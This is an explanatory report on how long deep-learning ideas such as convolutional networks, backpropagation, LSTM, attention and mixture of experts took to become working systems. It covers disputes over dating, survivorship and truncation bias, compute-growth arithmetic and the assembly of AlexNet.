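# How long deep-learning ideas take to work, and why they look obvious afterwards

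## What counts as an idea, a working system and the time between them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers train many-layered neural networks on examples, whereas older approaches relied on rules that people wrote by hand. It is behind today's image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Researchers published most of its central ideas years, sometimes decades, before anyone got good results from them, and the ideas tended to look obvious once the results came. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, dates the standard method for training networks to 1970 and estimates that it took four decades to become widely accepted. He is a computer scientist whose own group did some of the work he describes, and other people would choose different start and end dates.

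### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function called the activation function, and passes the result to the layer above. In a network for reading digits, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the top layer has ten units, one per digit. "Deep" means only that there are several layers in between. The architecture specifies how many layers and units there are, which units connect to which, and which weights have to stay equal to one another.

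Training is the search for good weights. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, lay out the recipe, and its core has not changed much since. Someone collects training data, most often inputs with the right answer attached (labelled data; learning from them is supervised learning). A loss function turns the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers into a single number, E. Gradient descent lowers E in small steps: for every weight, work out whether E would rise or fall if that weight went up a little, then move the weight in whichever direction makes E fall. In symbols:

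W_new = W_old − ε × ∂E/∂W

Here W stands for all the weights, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing the slope for every weight in one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Without it, one would have to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network for each change.

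The error that matters in practice is the error on the test set, a set of examples not used in training. A benchmark is a shared test set with an agreed score, which rival groups use to compare their methods. LeCun and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the gap between test error and training error is roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the network (loosely, how many different patterns it could fit), and k and α are constants, with α between 0.5 and 1. The rule predates today's very large networks and fits them poorly. Under this rule, a bigger network needs more data to keep this gap the same. It also needs more compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

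### Insight, working system, lag

In this report, an idea's *foundational insight* is its first public statement in a form that someone could have tried to build. The *working system* is the first system that used the idea and beat the best rival methods on a task people cared about. The *lag* is the time between the two.

Counting the lag from the earliest mathematics behind an idea makes it too long to be useful. Schmidhuber opens his history of the field with Leibniz, who published the chain rule in 1676, about three centuries before backpropagation, but no reader of Leibniz could have set about building a neural network. Schmidhuber describes backpropagation as an efficient way of applying the chain rule to a big network, and credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing it first, in 1970. Linnainmaa's method was a general method of calculation. Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks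 in 1982, and David Rumelhart and colleagues showed in the mid-1980s that it produces useful internal features. At the other end of the lag, requiring a system to beat its rivals excludes demonstrations that show only that an idea can run.

People can still disagree widely about what "the idea" is and which task should count. Convolutional networks, which became the dominant architecture in computer vision in the 2010s, are an example.

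### Dating the convolutional network

An ordinary network handles images inefficiently. If every unit in the first layer connects to every pixel, a hundred units need several tens of thousands of weights, as LeCun and colleagues point out, and the network has to learn to detect the same pen stroke separately at each position where it might appear. A convolutional network instead uses small detectors that each cover a patch of a few pixels, with copies that have identical weights covering the rest of the image. Layers between the detector layers shrink the resulting maps, so that a feature's exact position matters less and less in later layers.

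Kunihiko Fukushima, of the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, described this arrangement in full in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). He modelled it on a theory of how the visual system of animals is organised. The cells were arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane had the same input connections, shifted in position from one cell to the next. He trained the network without labels. When a pattern appeared, the procedure strengthened the connections of the cells that responded most strongly and made the same change to every other cell in the same plane. In a computer simulation, each pattern came to activate one particular cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared on the input. Fukushima also had a practical use in mind, because the optical character readers of the time coped badly with off-centre characters. He had published preliminary reports in 1979,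 the year Schmidhuber gives.

The Neocognitron had no procedure for training all its layers towards the right answers. LeCun and colleagues say that none was available then. Schmidhuber would presumably object that Linnainmaa had published one nine years earlier, though apparently nobody had yet proposed it for neural networks. Schmidhuber says that Alex Waibel combined convolution, shared weights and backpropagation for speech in 1987.

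Yann LeCun's team at AT&T Bell Laboratories produced the combination for images. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, plus 2,549 printed digits. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, because many connections shared the same weight. Training took about three days on a Sun workstation. The error rate was 1% when the network could decline to answer on the hardest 9% of the handwritten test digits. The team note that they set the thresholds for declining on the test digits themselves, which makes the result look better than it should. They compare their design with Fukushima's and name backpropagation as the notable difference. They claim only that their results "appear to be at the state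 of the art".

Cheque reading supplied a harder test. According to LeCun and colleagues, banks considered an automatic reader worth having once it read half the cheques with under 1% error and passed the remainder to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques their system, with a convolutional network at its core, read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%; its predecessor had managed 68% correct at the same error rate. In 1995 systems integrators ran an independent test and found it superior to the other commercial readers, though this is the builders' own report of that test. American banks began using it in June 1996. (The paper has it reading millions of cheques a month in the introduction and millions a day in the results section. Either way, somebody cared about the task.)

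*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network became known as AlexNet, and most people date the deep-learning boom from its victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber prefers an earlier date. His team's DanNet, a convolutional network running on graphics processors, won a contest in recognizing Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and one in recognizing traffic signs that August. He admits that his history may look like a conflict of interest, but the contest dates are a matter of record. The dispute is over how much those contests count.

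The lags in years, for each starting point and each candidate working system, come out as follows.

| Clock starts | Postal digits, 1989 | Cheque test, 1995 | DanNet, 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's preliminary reports, 1979 | 10 | 16 | 32 | 33 |
| Fukushima's full paper, 1980 | 9 | 15 | 31 | 32 |
| Waibel's speech network, 1987 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 25 |
| LeCun's digit network, 1989 | 0 | 6 | 22 | 23 |

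Counting from the banks' first use of the cheque reader in 1996, and not from the test, adds a year to that column.

The gap is therefore anywhere from zero to 33 years, and every figure is calculated correctly. Most of the spread comes from two choices. The first is whether the idea includes backpropagation, since Fukushima had the architecture but not backpropagation. The second is which task the system has to do. Naming the object in a photograph needed a network with some 23,000 times as many weights as one that reads a tidy digit in a 16-by-16 grid.

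Taken strictly, the definitions above favour a lag of about 15 years, from 1980 to 1995, because Fukushima's 1980 design could be built, and he built it, while the 1995 cheque reader beat its commercial competitors at a job banks would pay for. If the task is general image recognition, the lag is 32 years, which is also a reasonable answer. A lag means very little unless the idea and the task are stated with it, and people can usually choose dates that make the wait look long or short.

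### What the idea was waiting for

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors and by then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, gave his explanation of the wait in a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. He said "the ideas were all there", but the field lacked a lot of labelled data and a lot of compute. Once those existed, the field still needed enough conviction to act on the belief that the existing ideas would work if somebody combined them with enough of both. He also complained that no benchmark of the time was hard enough for a good score to end an argument, so people went on debating which methods were right. This complicates dating, because a system can't visibly beat its rivals until a suitable test exists, and some of the 32 years to AlexNet may be a delay in measurement.

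LeCun and colleagues had given a very similar list in 1998 to explain why learning had begun to replace hand-built methods over the previous decade: cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases, and powerful learning techniques. There was already enough data and compute for digits by then, but photographs later required more of both. A forecaster would want to know how much of each thing a new task will need, and the list gives only the kinds of thing an idea may lack.

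A lack of conviction can also delay a working system. Geoffrey Hinton, another of AlexNet's authors, recalled in a 2018 interview that machine-learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on handwritten digits. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, a 2022 review, quotes the interview.

Sutskever's list should also include *training details*, the choices that leave the main idea unchanged but can decide whether it works. These include the starting weights, the activation function, normalisation (keeping the numbers inside the network in a convenient range), the learning rate and the weighting of the parts of a loss. For example, LeCun and colleagues rescaled their pixel values so that the average input was about zero, because this speeds up learning. They also chose the network's target outputs to keep its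 units off the flat ends of the activation curve, where the slope almost vanishes and training becomes very slow. Neither choice is part of the idea of a convolutional network, but a team that got such things wrong could easily have concluded that the idea was no good.

Sutskever says he first believed in deep networks in 2010, when James Martens trained one with ten layers from scratch, using a more elaborate method related to gradient descent. Schmidhuber's account of that year is that his colleague Dan Ciresan set a record on a standard digit benchmark with plain backpropagation, which he credits to the speed of graphics processors. Both accounts can be true, since a better training method and faster hardware may be two ways to overcome the same obstacle. If so, it makes little sense to ask which one the field was waiting for.

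Still, any one of these ingredients can cause a delay by itself. As a first approximation, a working system appears when the last of them does:

t(system) = max[ t(idea), t(data), t(compute), t(details), t(conviction) ]

The formula is too rigid, since ingredients can partly substitute for one another, but it does show that supplying one ingredient early doesn't help while another is missing. It also shows that a failed attempt looks much the same from outside whichever ingredient is missing, so observers struggle to tell whether the idea needs a faster computer, needs a different learning rate, or is simply wrong.

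A single architecture, whose start and finish dates can shift this much, can't show how long deep-learning ideas usually take to work. Estimating that requires many ideas, with a stated start and finish for each. We also need to ask what accounts for the delay and how much each factor contributes. The hardest question is whether anyone can predict the length of the delay before it ends.

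## How long past ideas took

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross made one of the few attempts to measure how long several AI ideas took to work. In a short 2016 essay for Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-publicised advances.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
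| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
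| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet nears human level at classifying objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| 2015: Google DeepMind matches humans at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

(A hidden Markov model is a statistical model of sequences, NegaScout is a way of searching through possible moves, and Q-learning is a way of learning from rewards which action to take. Tokens are words or pieces of words.)

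Wissner-Gross inferred that a lack of data may have held AI back more than a lack of algorithms. He thought the right algorithm had often already been published, but led to a breakthrough only once somebody produced a large, good dataset for it. He suggested that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

The inference is much weaker than it looks, because he dated the algorithms and the datasets by different rules. He dated each algorithm from the older one it was based on, but each dataset from the version the team used. Watson's documents count as one year old because somebody had updated them the year before, although they included Wikipedia, which had been online since 2001. By the rule he used for algorithms, Wikipedia would be ten years old. GoogLeNet's design was new that year, so its algorithm would have an age of zero by the rule he used for datasets.

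We should also expect young datasets even if a lack of data never delayed a breakthrough. A general algorithm is used for many tasks over several decades, while each task gets new data every few years. Suppose a suitable dataset comes out every five years, and a breakthrough arrives at a random moment for an unrelated reason, such as a faster chip. The newest dataset will then be zero to five years old, with an average of 2.5 years, which is close to the 2.7 years Wissner-Gross found.

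He left out compute. The computers in these cases were probably about as new as the data, so the same reasoning would make hardware the bottleneck. Hardware is the more usual explanation for Deep Blue. IBM built special chess chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, and the grandmaster games mainly helped with the openings.

The list also has only six entries, all of them successes. A fair test would include cases where applying an old algorithm to a large new dataset produced little progress, and a list of famous advances can't include those. One entry also looks wrong. It dates human-level recognition of spontaneous speech to 1994, but Microsoft researchers first claimed human parity in transcribing telephone conversations in 2016.

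His forecast has held up better than his argument. He thought that, with the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to complete standardised examinations within a few years. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed many such examinations in 2023. But GPT-4 uses the Transformer, which Google researchers published the year after his essay, and training it took far more compute than anyone had used for a model in 2016. Data probably did delay some of the six advances, especially image recognition, but we can't work out by how much from the ages in the table.

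### Seven deep-learning ideas

Only GoogLeNet and the Atari player were deep-learning systems. If we list only deep-learning ideas, we can use the stricter measure, the time from foundational insight to working system. By that measure, backpropagation took 13 years, from Werbos's proposal in 1982 to the cheque reader of 1995.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, traces the history of his group's best-known design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It is a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so can process sequences such as speech. His student Sepp Hochreiter had analysed in 1991 why such networks failed to learn over many steps. A technical report on the LSTM followed in 1995, the year Schmidhuber says peer reviewers first rejected it, and a journal paper in 1997. The version that people later used dates from 1999 and 2000. By Schmidhuber's own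 judgement, his group's 2007 speech recogniser was the first superior one of its kind. In 2009 LSTMs won three handwriting competitions, in French, Farsi and Arabic. Because those competitions had outside judges, 2009 is the safer end date, which gives a lag of 14 years from the 1995 report.

More recent ideas took less time. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to machine translation, which lets the network learn which words of the original to weigh most as it produces each word. The Transformer, which relies on attention throughout, beat the best translation systems in 2017. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. By 2021, such models had overtaken the best rival image generators. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on people's choices between pairs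 of behaviours. OpenAI used the method in 2022 for InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of a model a hundred times larger. Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a language model on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI trained o1 in a similar way in 2024, using large-scale reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

| Idea | First statement | Working system | Lag in years | Other defensible dates | Lag in years |
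|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1982 | 1995, cheque reader | 13 | 1970 to 2010 | 40 |
| LSTM | 1995 | 2009, handwriting contests | 14 | 1991 to 2015 | 24 |
| Attention | 2014 | 2017, Transformer | 3 | 1991 to 2017 | 26 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2021, image generation | 6 | 1997 to 2021 | 24 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, language and translation | 26 | 1991 to 2011 | 20 |
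| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2022, InstructGPT | 5 | 2011 to 2022 | 11 |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 2022 | 2024, o1 | 2 | 1992 to 2024 | 32 |
| Median | | | 6 | | 24 |

A reasonable person could argue for the other dates. Schmidhuber counts backpropagation from Linnainmaa's publication to the digit record of 2010, and he dates attention to 1991. The LSTM's dates could run from Hochreiter's thesis to Google's speech recognition on phones. Diffusion models build on physics that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. Researchers were already training simple agents from comparisons in 2011, and in 1992 Ronald Williams had published a general method for rewarding a network's choices. The 2011 date for mixture of experts is Watson's.

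Using the second set of dates raises the median from 6 years to 24, so the choice of dates matters as much here as it did for the convolutional network. The second set tends to start from a more general idea, and more general ideas are older. Williams, for example, presented his method without mentioning reasoning.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts has the longest lag in the first set. This design combines several networks, called experts, with another network, the gate, which sets how much weight each expert gets for a given input. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 1991 paper on it by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, and a 1994 paper in which Jordan and Jacobs arranged the experts in a hierarchy. The aim then was for different experts to learn to handle different kinds of input, and the computer still ran every expert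 on every input.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, changed the gate so that it gives most experts a weight of exactly zero. The output for an input x is

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is the weight from the gate. Wherever Gᵢ(x) is zero, the computer can skip expert i. Take 1,000 experts with a million weights each, and let the gate pick four. The layer holds a billion weights, but each input costs only about as much arithmetic as a network with four million. Shazeer and colleagues used up to thousands of experts and ran a handful per example. For very large numbers they added a second level, where the first gate picks groups and a gate inside each group picks experts. They reported better results than the best existing systems on language modelling and translation, at a lower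 computing cost.

Running only a few of the experts would have saved little computation in 1991, when the networks were small. The sparse version also needed changes to training. Without them, the gate tends to keep selecting the same few experts, because those get the most training and so become the best choice. The 2017 team added a term to the loss that penalised uneven use.

It is debatable whether this was still the 1991 idea. The wait was 26 years, or 20 if Watson counts, if the idea is a learned division of labour, but the idea of skipping most of the network was only a few years old in 2017.

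General use took longer still. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) lists the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Nine of them still ran the whole network for every token, and the exception was Huawei's PanGu-Σ. Sparse designs then became common among the largest openly released models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion and uses 32 billion. The lag therefore leaves out the further six or seven years it took most builders of large open models to copy the first system that won.

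### Disputes over who came first

Several of the early dates come from Schmidhuber, who has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. He dates generative adversarial networks to his own 1990 work, although the paper that named them appeared in 2014. In the 1990 design, one network produced outputs and another predicted how the environment would react to them. The predictor was trained to minimize its errors, while the first network was trained to maximize them. Schmidhuber regards the 2014 version as a special case in which the environment's reaction is simply yes or no, depending on whether an output belongs to a given set, such as real photographs.

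Hinton answered Schmidhuber on backpropagation in 2020, after the Honda Prize had credited Hinton with inventing it. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes the reply. Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented the method, that Rumelhart had found it independently long after people in other fields, and that he and Rumelhart hadn't known the history when they first published. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular. He called it a rare case where an academic "feels he has got too much credit for something". The two men hardly disagree about the facts here. Schmidhuber's rule, which Synced also quotes, is that the inventor should get credit for inventing and the populariser for popularising.

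LeCun rejects the rule itself. He told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber seems to want whoever had "the germ of an idea" to get all the credit for what follows. In an interview in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he listed the steps as having the idea, getting it to work on a toy problem and then on a real one, explaining why it works, and deploying it. He calls writing down an idea without experiments or theory "flag-planting". Schmidhuber replied, again in Analytics India Magazine, that time stamps on publications and patents determine priority in science, and that Einstein didn't build the GPS.

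Time stamps and LeCun's chain are both useful for measuring a lag, because time stamps fix the start and the chain includes the finish. The argument is about credit, which we don't need to assign to measure a lag. We still have to decide whether the early paper and the late system contain the same idea. One workable test is to ask whether a competent reader of the early paper, given the later computers and data, could have built the later system without thinking of anything else important.

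Attention is a close call under this test. Schmidhuber says his networks of March 1991 were, apart from normalisation, Transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. By his own account, the standard Transformer also includes a projection and a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. A reader in 1991 would probably also have had to think of stacking such layers and training on all the words of a sentence at once. The lag is 26 years if those additions are details, but much shorter if they were the real insight. The first table of deep-learning dates uses 2014 because later translation systems clearly descend from that year's work, but this is a judgement. For adversarial networks, replacing the environment with a yes-or-no answer looks like a small step now, although apparently nobody took it for twenty years.

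Hinton's remark about Rumelhart also complicates how to interpret the lag from 1970. If Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation without having read Linnainmaa, then part of that lag arose because people who could use the work hadn't read it, not because they were waiting for faster computers. This kind of delay is common outside AI.

### Papers that science noticed late

People who study citations call a paper a Sleeping Beauty if other researchers ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) measured this pattern in 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences, spanning more than a century. Earlier studies had used thresholds, such as a minimum number of years without attention, and concluded that such papers were rare. Ke and colleagues wanted a score that needed no thresholds.

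They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. Then they add up how far the real curve falls below the line:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication (year 0) to the year with the most citations. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations in years 0 through 9 and 20 in year 10 scores 90. A paper "wakes" in the year when its citation curve lies farthest from the line.

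Ke and colleagues found that scores run continuously from low to extreme, with fewer papers at higher scores and no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. Chance doesn't explain the high scores. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scores 1,722.

The extreme cases took much longer than deep learning. Among the 15 highest-scoring papers, citations began to rise sharply between 46 and 101 years after publication, with a median of 67. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way of simplifying data, reached that point in 2002. William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 paper on how to make graphitic oxide reached it in 2007. These are the most extreme of 22 million papers, so they don't show how long the delay typically is.

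A method may work long before the paper describing it is widely cited. Hummers and Offeman could make graphitic oxide in 1958, but other people found a reason to want it only later. In Ke and colleagues' study, about 80% of the top sleepers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, which suggests that papers often become widely cited when another field discovers them. Backpropagation, which came to neural networks from outside, fits that description fairly well.

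Long neglect is nevertheless a bad sign for any particular paper. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, cites his earlier finding that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the less likely it is to start attracting many, and that this chance drops rapidly. An old, neglected idea will therefore probably stay neglected, even though the histories of successful fields include many that did not.

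Patents offer another way to trace research into use. In a set of 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, 80% of the cited articles connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of the patents connect back to an article. The chains typically have two to four links. This gives some support to the belief that most research eventually connects to practical invention, but the length of a chain doesn't show how many years it took, since three links could span anywhere from four years to forty. The 80% also excludes articles that nobody cited, which would include most of the failures.

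### How fast ideas spread between language models

Among recent language models, the wait between an idea's publication and its use looks very short. Cottier and colleagues identified 26 innovations from companies, traced each to its earliest publication, and checked which of the ten largest documented models used it. Google's 14 innovations had 55 adoptions in total, OpenAI's five had 19, and Meta's three had 13, so the average innovation from each of these companies was used in about four of the ten models. All 26 innovations were published in 2016 or later, so each took at most about seven years to get into some of the world's largest models.

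Some ideas took much less time. PaLM, a Google model of April 2022, used a more efficient form of attention from 2019, an activation function from 2020 and a way of encoding word order from 2021. Each of these replaces one part of a system that already works, so a team can train a small model with and without it and learn within days or weeks whether it helps. Nobody could have tested backpropagation that way in 1982, because there was no successful network to add it to.

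The selection rules also keep long waits off the list. Cottier and colleagues looked for origins only among papers in the citation trees of a 2023 survey or of the models themselves, so a forgotten precursor wouldn't count. They date mixture of experts to 2017, not 1991. They also dropped innovations whose origin they couldn't settle. One was weight decay, a common technique for keeping a network's weights small, whose history goes back as far as a 1943 mathematical paper. Dated to 1943, it would have had a lag of about 80 years, by far the longest on the list. They describe their choices of innovations, origins and models as "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat this part of their results with particular caution.

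### Have the waits become shorter?

In the first set of dates for the seven deep-learning ideas, the three from before 2000 took 13, 14 and 26 years, an average of 17.7. The four from 2014 onwards took 3, 6, 5 and 2 years, an average of 4. The later average is about three quarters lower, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the wait has shrunk by that much.

A table of successful ideas includes recent ones only if they worked quickly. An idea first stated in 2017 that will take 15 years to work is still an obscure paper that looks like a failure in 2026, so it is left out. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes lags appear to shrink even when nothing has changed.

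A small model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that the average wait has always been m years and that an idea's chance of starting to work is the same in every year it waits. Look at all the ideas stated T years ago, and keep only those that have worked by now. Their average lag will be

m − T / (e^(T/m) − 1)

With m set to 15 years and 2026 as the present, the formula gives 5.2 years for ideas from 2014, 4.8 for 2015, 4.1 for 2017 and 1.9 for 2022, the starting years of the four recent ideas. The average is 4.0, the same as their actual average. More than half of the ideas from 2017 would not have worked yet, so they would not be counted. For the starting years of the three older ideas, the formula gives an average of 11.4. The observed average would therefore drop from 11.4 years to 4.0 even if the true average stayed at 15.

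With only four ideas, the exact match is luck, but a lag of about this size is expected because it barely depends on the average wait, m. The predicted lag for the recent ideas is 3.8 years if m is 10 years and 4.2 years if m is 30. Recent successes would have short lags in either case, so they contain almost no information about how long ideas now take.

Ke and colleagues had the same problem with citations. Their data ran to 2011, but their 15 most extreme sleepers all date from 1958 or earlier. They acknowledge that later papers have had less chance to sleep for long, but argue that more time would change few scores, because nearly 90% of papers have already passed their peak and declined sharply. That is probably right for the great majority, but it can't rule out future sleepers, since a paper with three citations in its second year and none afterwards also looks past its peak until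 it wakes.

The older entries in the table may also be skewed by which ideas people remember. Historians of the field have less reason to write about an idea from 1990 that worked in 1992 than about one that took 25 years. If so, the old ideas that people still talk about took longer to work than old ideas in general, which again makes the past look slower than it was.

The waits may still have shortened. There are good reasons to expect that they have for many ideas, because far more people now work on neural networks, they share code, and they can try a new part on a system that already performs well. The three older lags also average 17.7 years, compared with the 11.4 years predicted by the model with no change. This is only slight evidence of shortening, because it comes from three famous examples.

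A fair comparison would give every idea the same amount of time. For example, it could compare the share of ideas first stated in 1991 that were working by 2001 with the share from 2015 that were working by 2025. Someone would have to draw up both lists without considering which ideas succeeded, perhaps by including every method in a year's conference proceedings, and most of those methods would be ones nobody remembers.

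## Waiting for computers and data

The simplest cause of a long lag is that an idea needs more computing than anyone can yet afford. Call the compute it needs C*, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions in a training run). If researchers' budgets start at C₀ and double every T months, then

wait = T × log₂(C*/C₀)

An idea that needs a thousand times the current budget is about ten doublings away, since 2^10 is 1,024. In general, the number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required budget to the current one.

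In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. It doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. Researchers who needed a thousand times more compute than they had would therefore have waited about 17 years at the old rate, but only about 5 at the new one.

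Both figures are rough. The trend before 2010 comes from only 19 systems, and the paper gives its doubling time as 18, 20 and 21 months in different places. The stated range of 17 to 29 months turns the 17 years into anything from 14 to 24. For the later period the range is 4 to 9 months, or roughly 3.5 to 7.5 years. Since the two ranges don't overlap, the speed-up itself is hard to doubt. It has also lasted. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* extended the series to May 2024 with three times as much data and found growth of about 4.1 times a year, which is still a doubling every six months. (Epoch AI is a research group that Sevilla and several of his co-authors founded.)

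According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, and since 2018 the largest factor has probably been the number of chips in each training cluster. Chips themselves did not start improving three times as fast in 2010. Before then, T was close to the two years or so that transistor density takes to double under Moore's law. After 2010, it depended mostly on how much people were willing to spend, which depends on how well the last system worked. A forecaster who sets T to six months therefore assumes that investors will stay enthusiastic.

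Chip production also sets a limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Training runs can grow faster only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or running longer, and neither can go on indefinitely. At that rate, closing the thousandfold shortfall would take 7.5 years.

C* doesn't stay fixed either, because researchers find ways to get the same result with less compute. If better methods halve C* every H months, the two trends add up:

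wait = log₂(C*/C₀) / (1/T + 1/H)

With H at 24 months, the 17-year wait drops to 9 years and the 5-year wait to 4, so better methods shorten the wait most when budgets grow slowly.

### How AlexNet came together

We can check the formula against the convolutional network. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network and reported in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) that it needed about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per digit and processed 167,693 digits during training. If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, the whole run took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. If the cards ran at 30% of that speed, training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

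That is a gap of about 8 million times, or 23 doublings. At 20 months per doubling, closing it would have taken 38 years, and AlexNet would have arrived in 2027. It arrived in 2012 because its makers used about 500 times as much compute as the old trend would have allowed that year. They trained it on two consumer graphics cards, so the jump had little to do with a large budget.

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the images to Fei-Fei Li, who began planning ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She had already built a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with more varied examples. For ImageNet, she took 22,000 nouns for countable things from WordNet, a large database of English words, and used Google's image search to find candidate pictures. People then had to check the pictures, which Li and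 her student Jia Deng calculated would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years.

Amazon had recently launched Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It cut the job to two years, and Li could afford to have three people look at each of the 14 million images. So building the dataset had to wait first for a searchable web full of photographs, and then for a cheap way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes each.

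The chips came from video games. An ordinary processor (CPU) works through its instructions mostly in order, while a graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds of small units that do the same simple calculation on different numbers at once. Games use this to draw the screen, and neural networks use it to multiply large tables of weights. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly 20 times faster on a GPU. Two years later, Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculation. Demand was low, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. He told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, but Nvidia refused when he then asked for a free one.

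According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky had written cuda-convnet, a fast CUDA program for convolutional networks, and used it on a much smaller set of images than ImageNet. In 2011 his fellow student Sutskever persuaded him to try the larger set. Krizhevsky extended the program to run on several GPUs and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He then spent a year adjusting its settings and retraining it. In eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*, Hinton credits Sutskever with the idea of trying ImageNet and Krizhevsky with making it work.

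Li had meanwhile turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with small improvements, and she began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for existing methods. In 2012 AlexNet had the right label among its top five predictions for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points better than the previous winner.

By 2009 CUDA and ImageNet both existed, and the architecture was 20 years old. Missing hardware and data can explain most of the wait up to about 2009. It took another three years for somebody to decide that the attempt was worthwhile, write fast code, and do the tuning.

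In *Nature of progress in deep learning*, a forum post from the same year as his rebuild, Karpathy is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who built image search, Mechanical Turk, GPUs and CUDA. He describes the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton on AlexNet as the "final assembly". He can't think of any single thing that anyone could have done to bring AlexNet forward by ten years.

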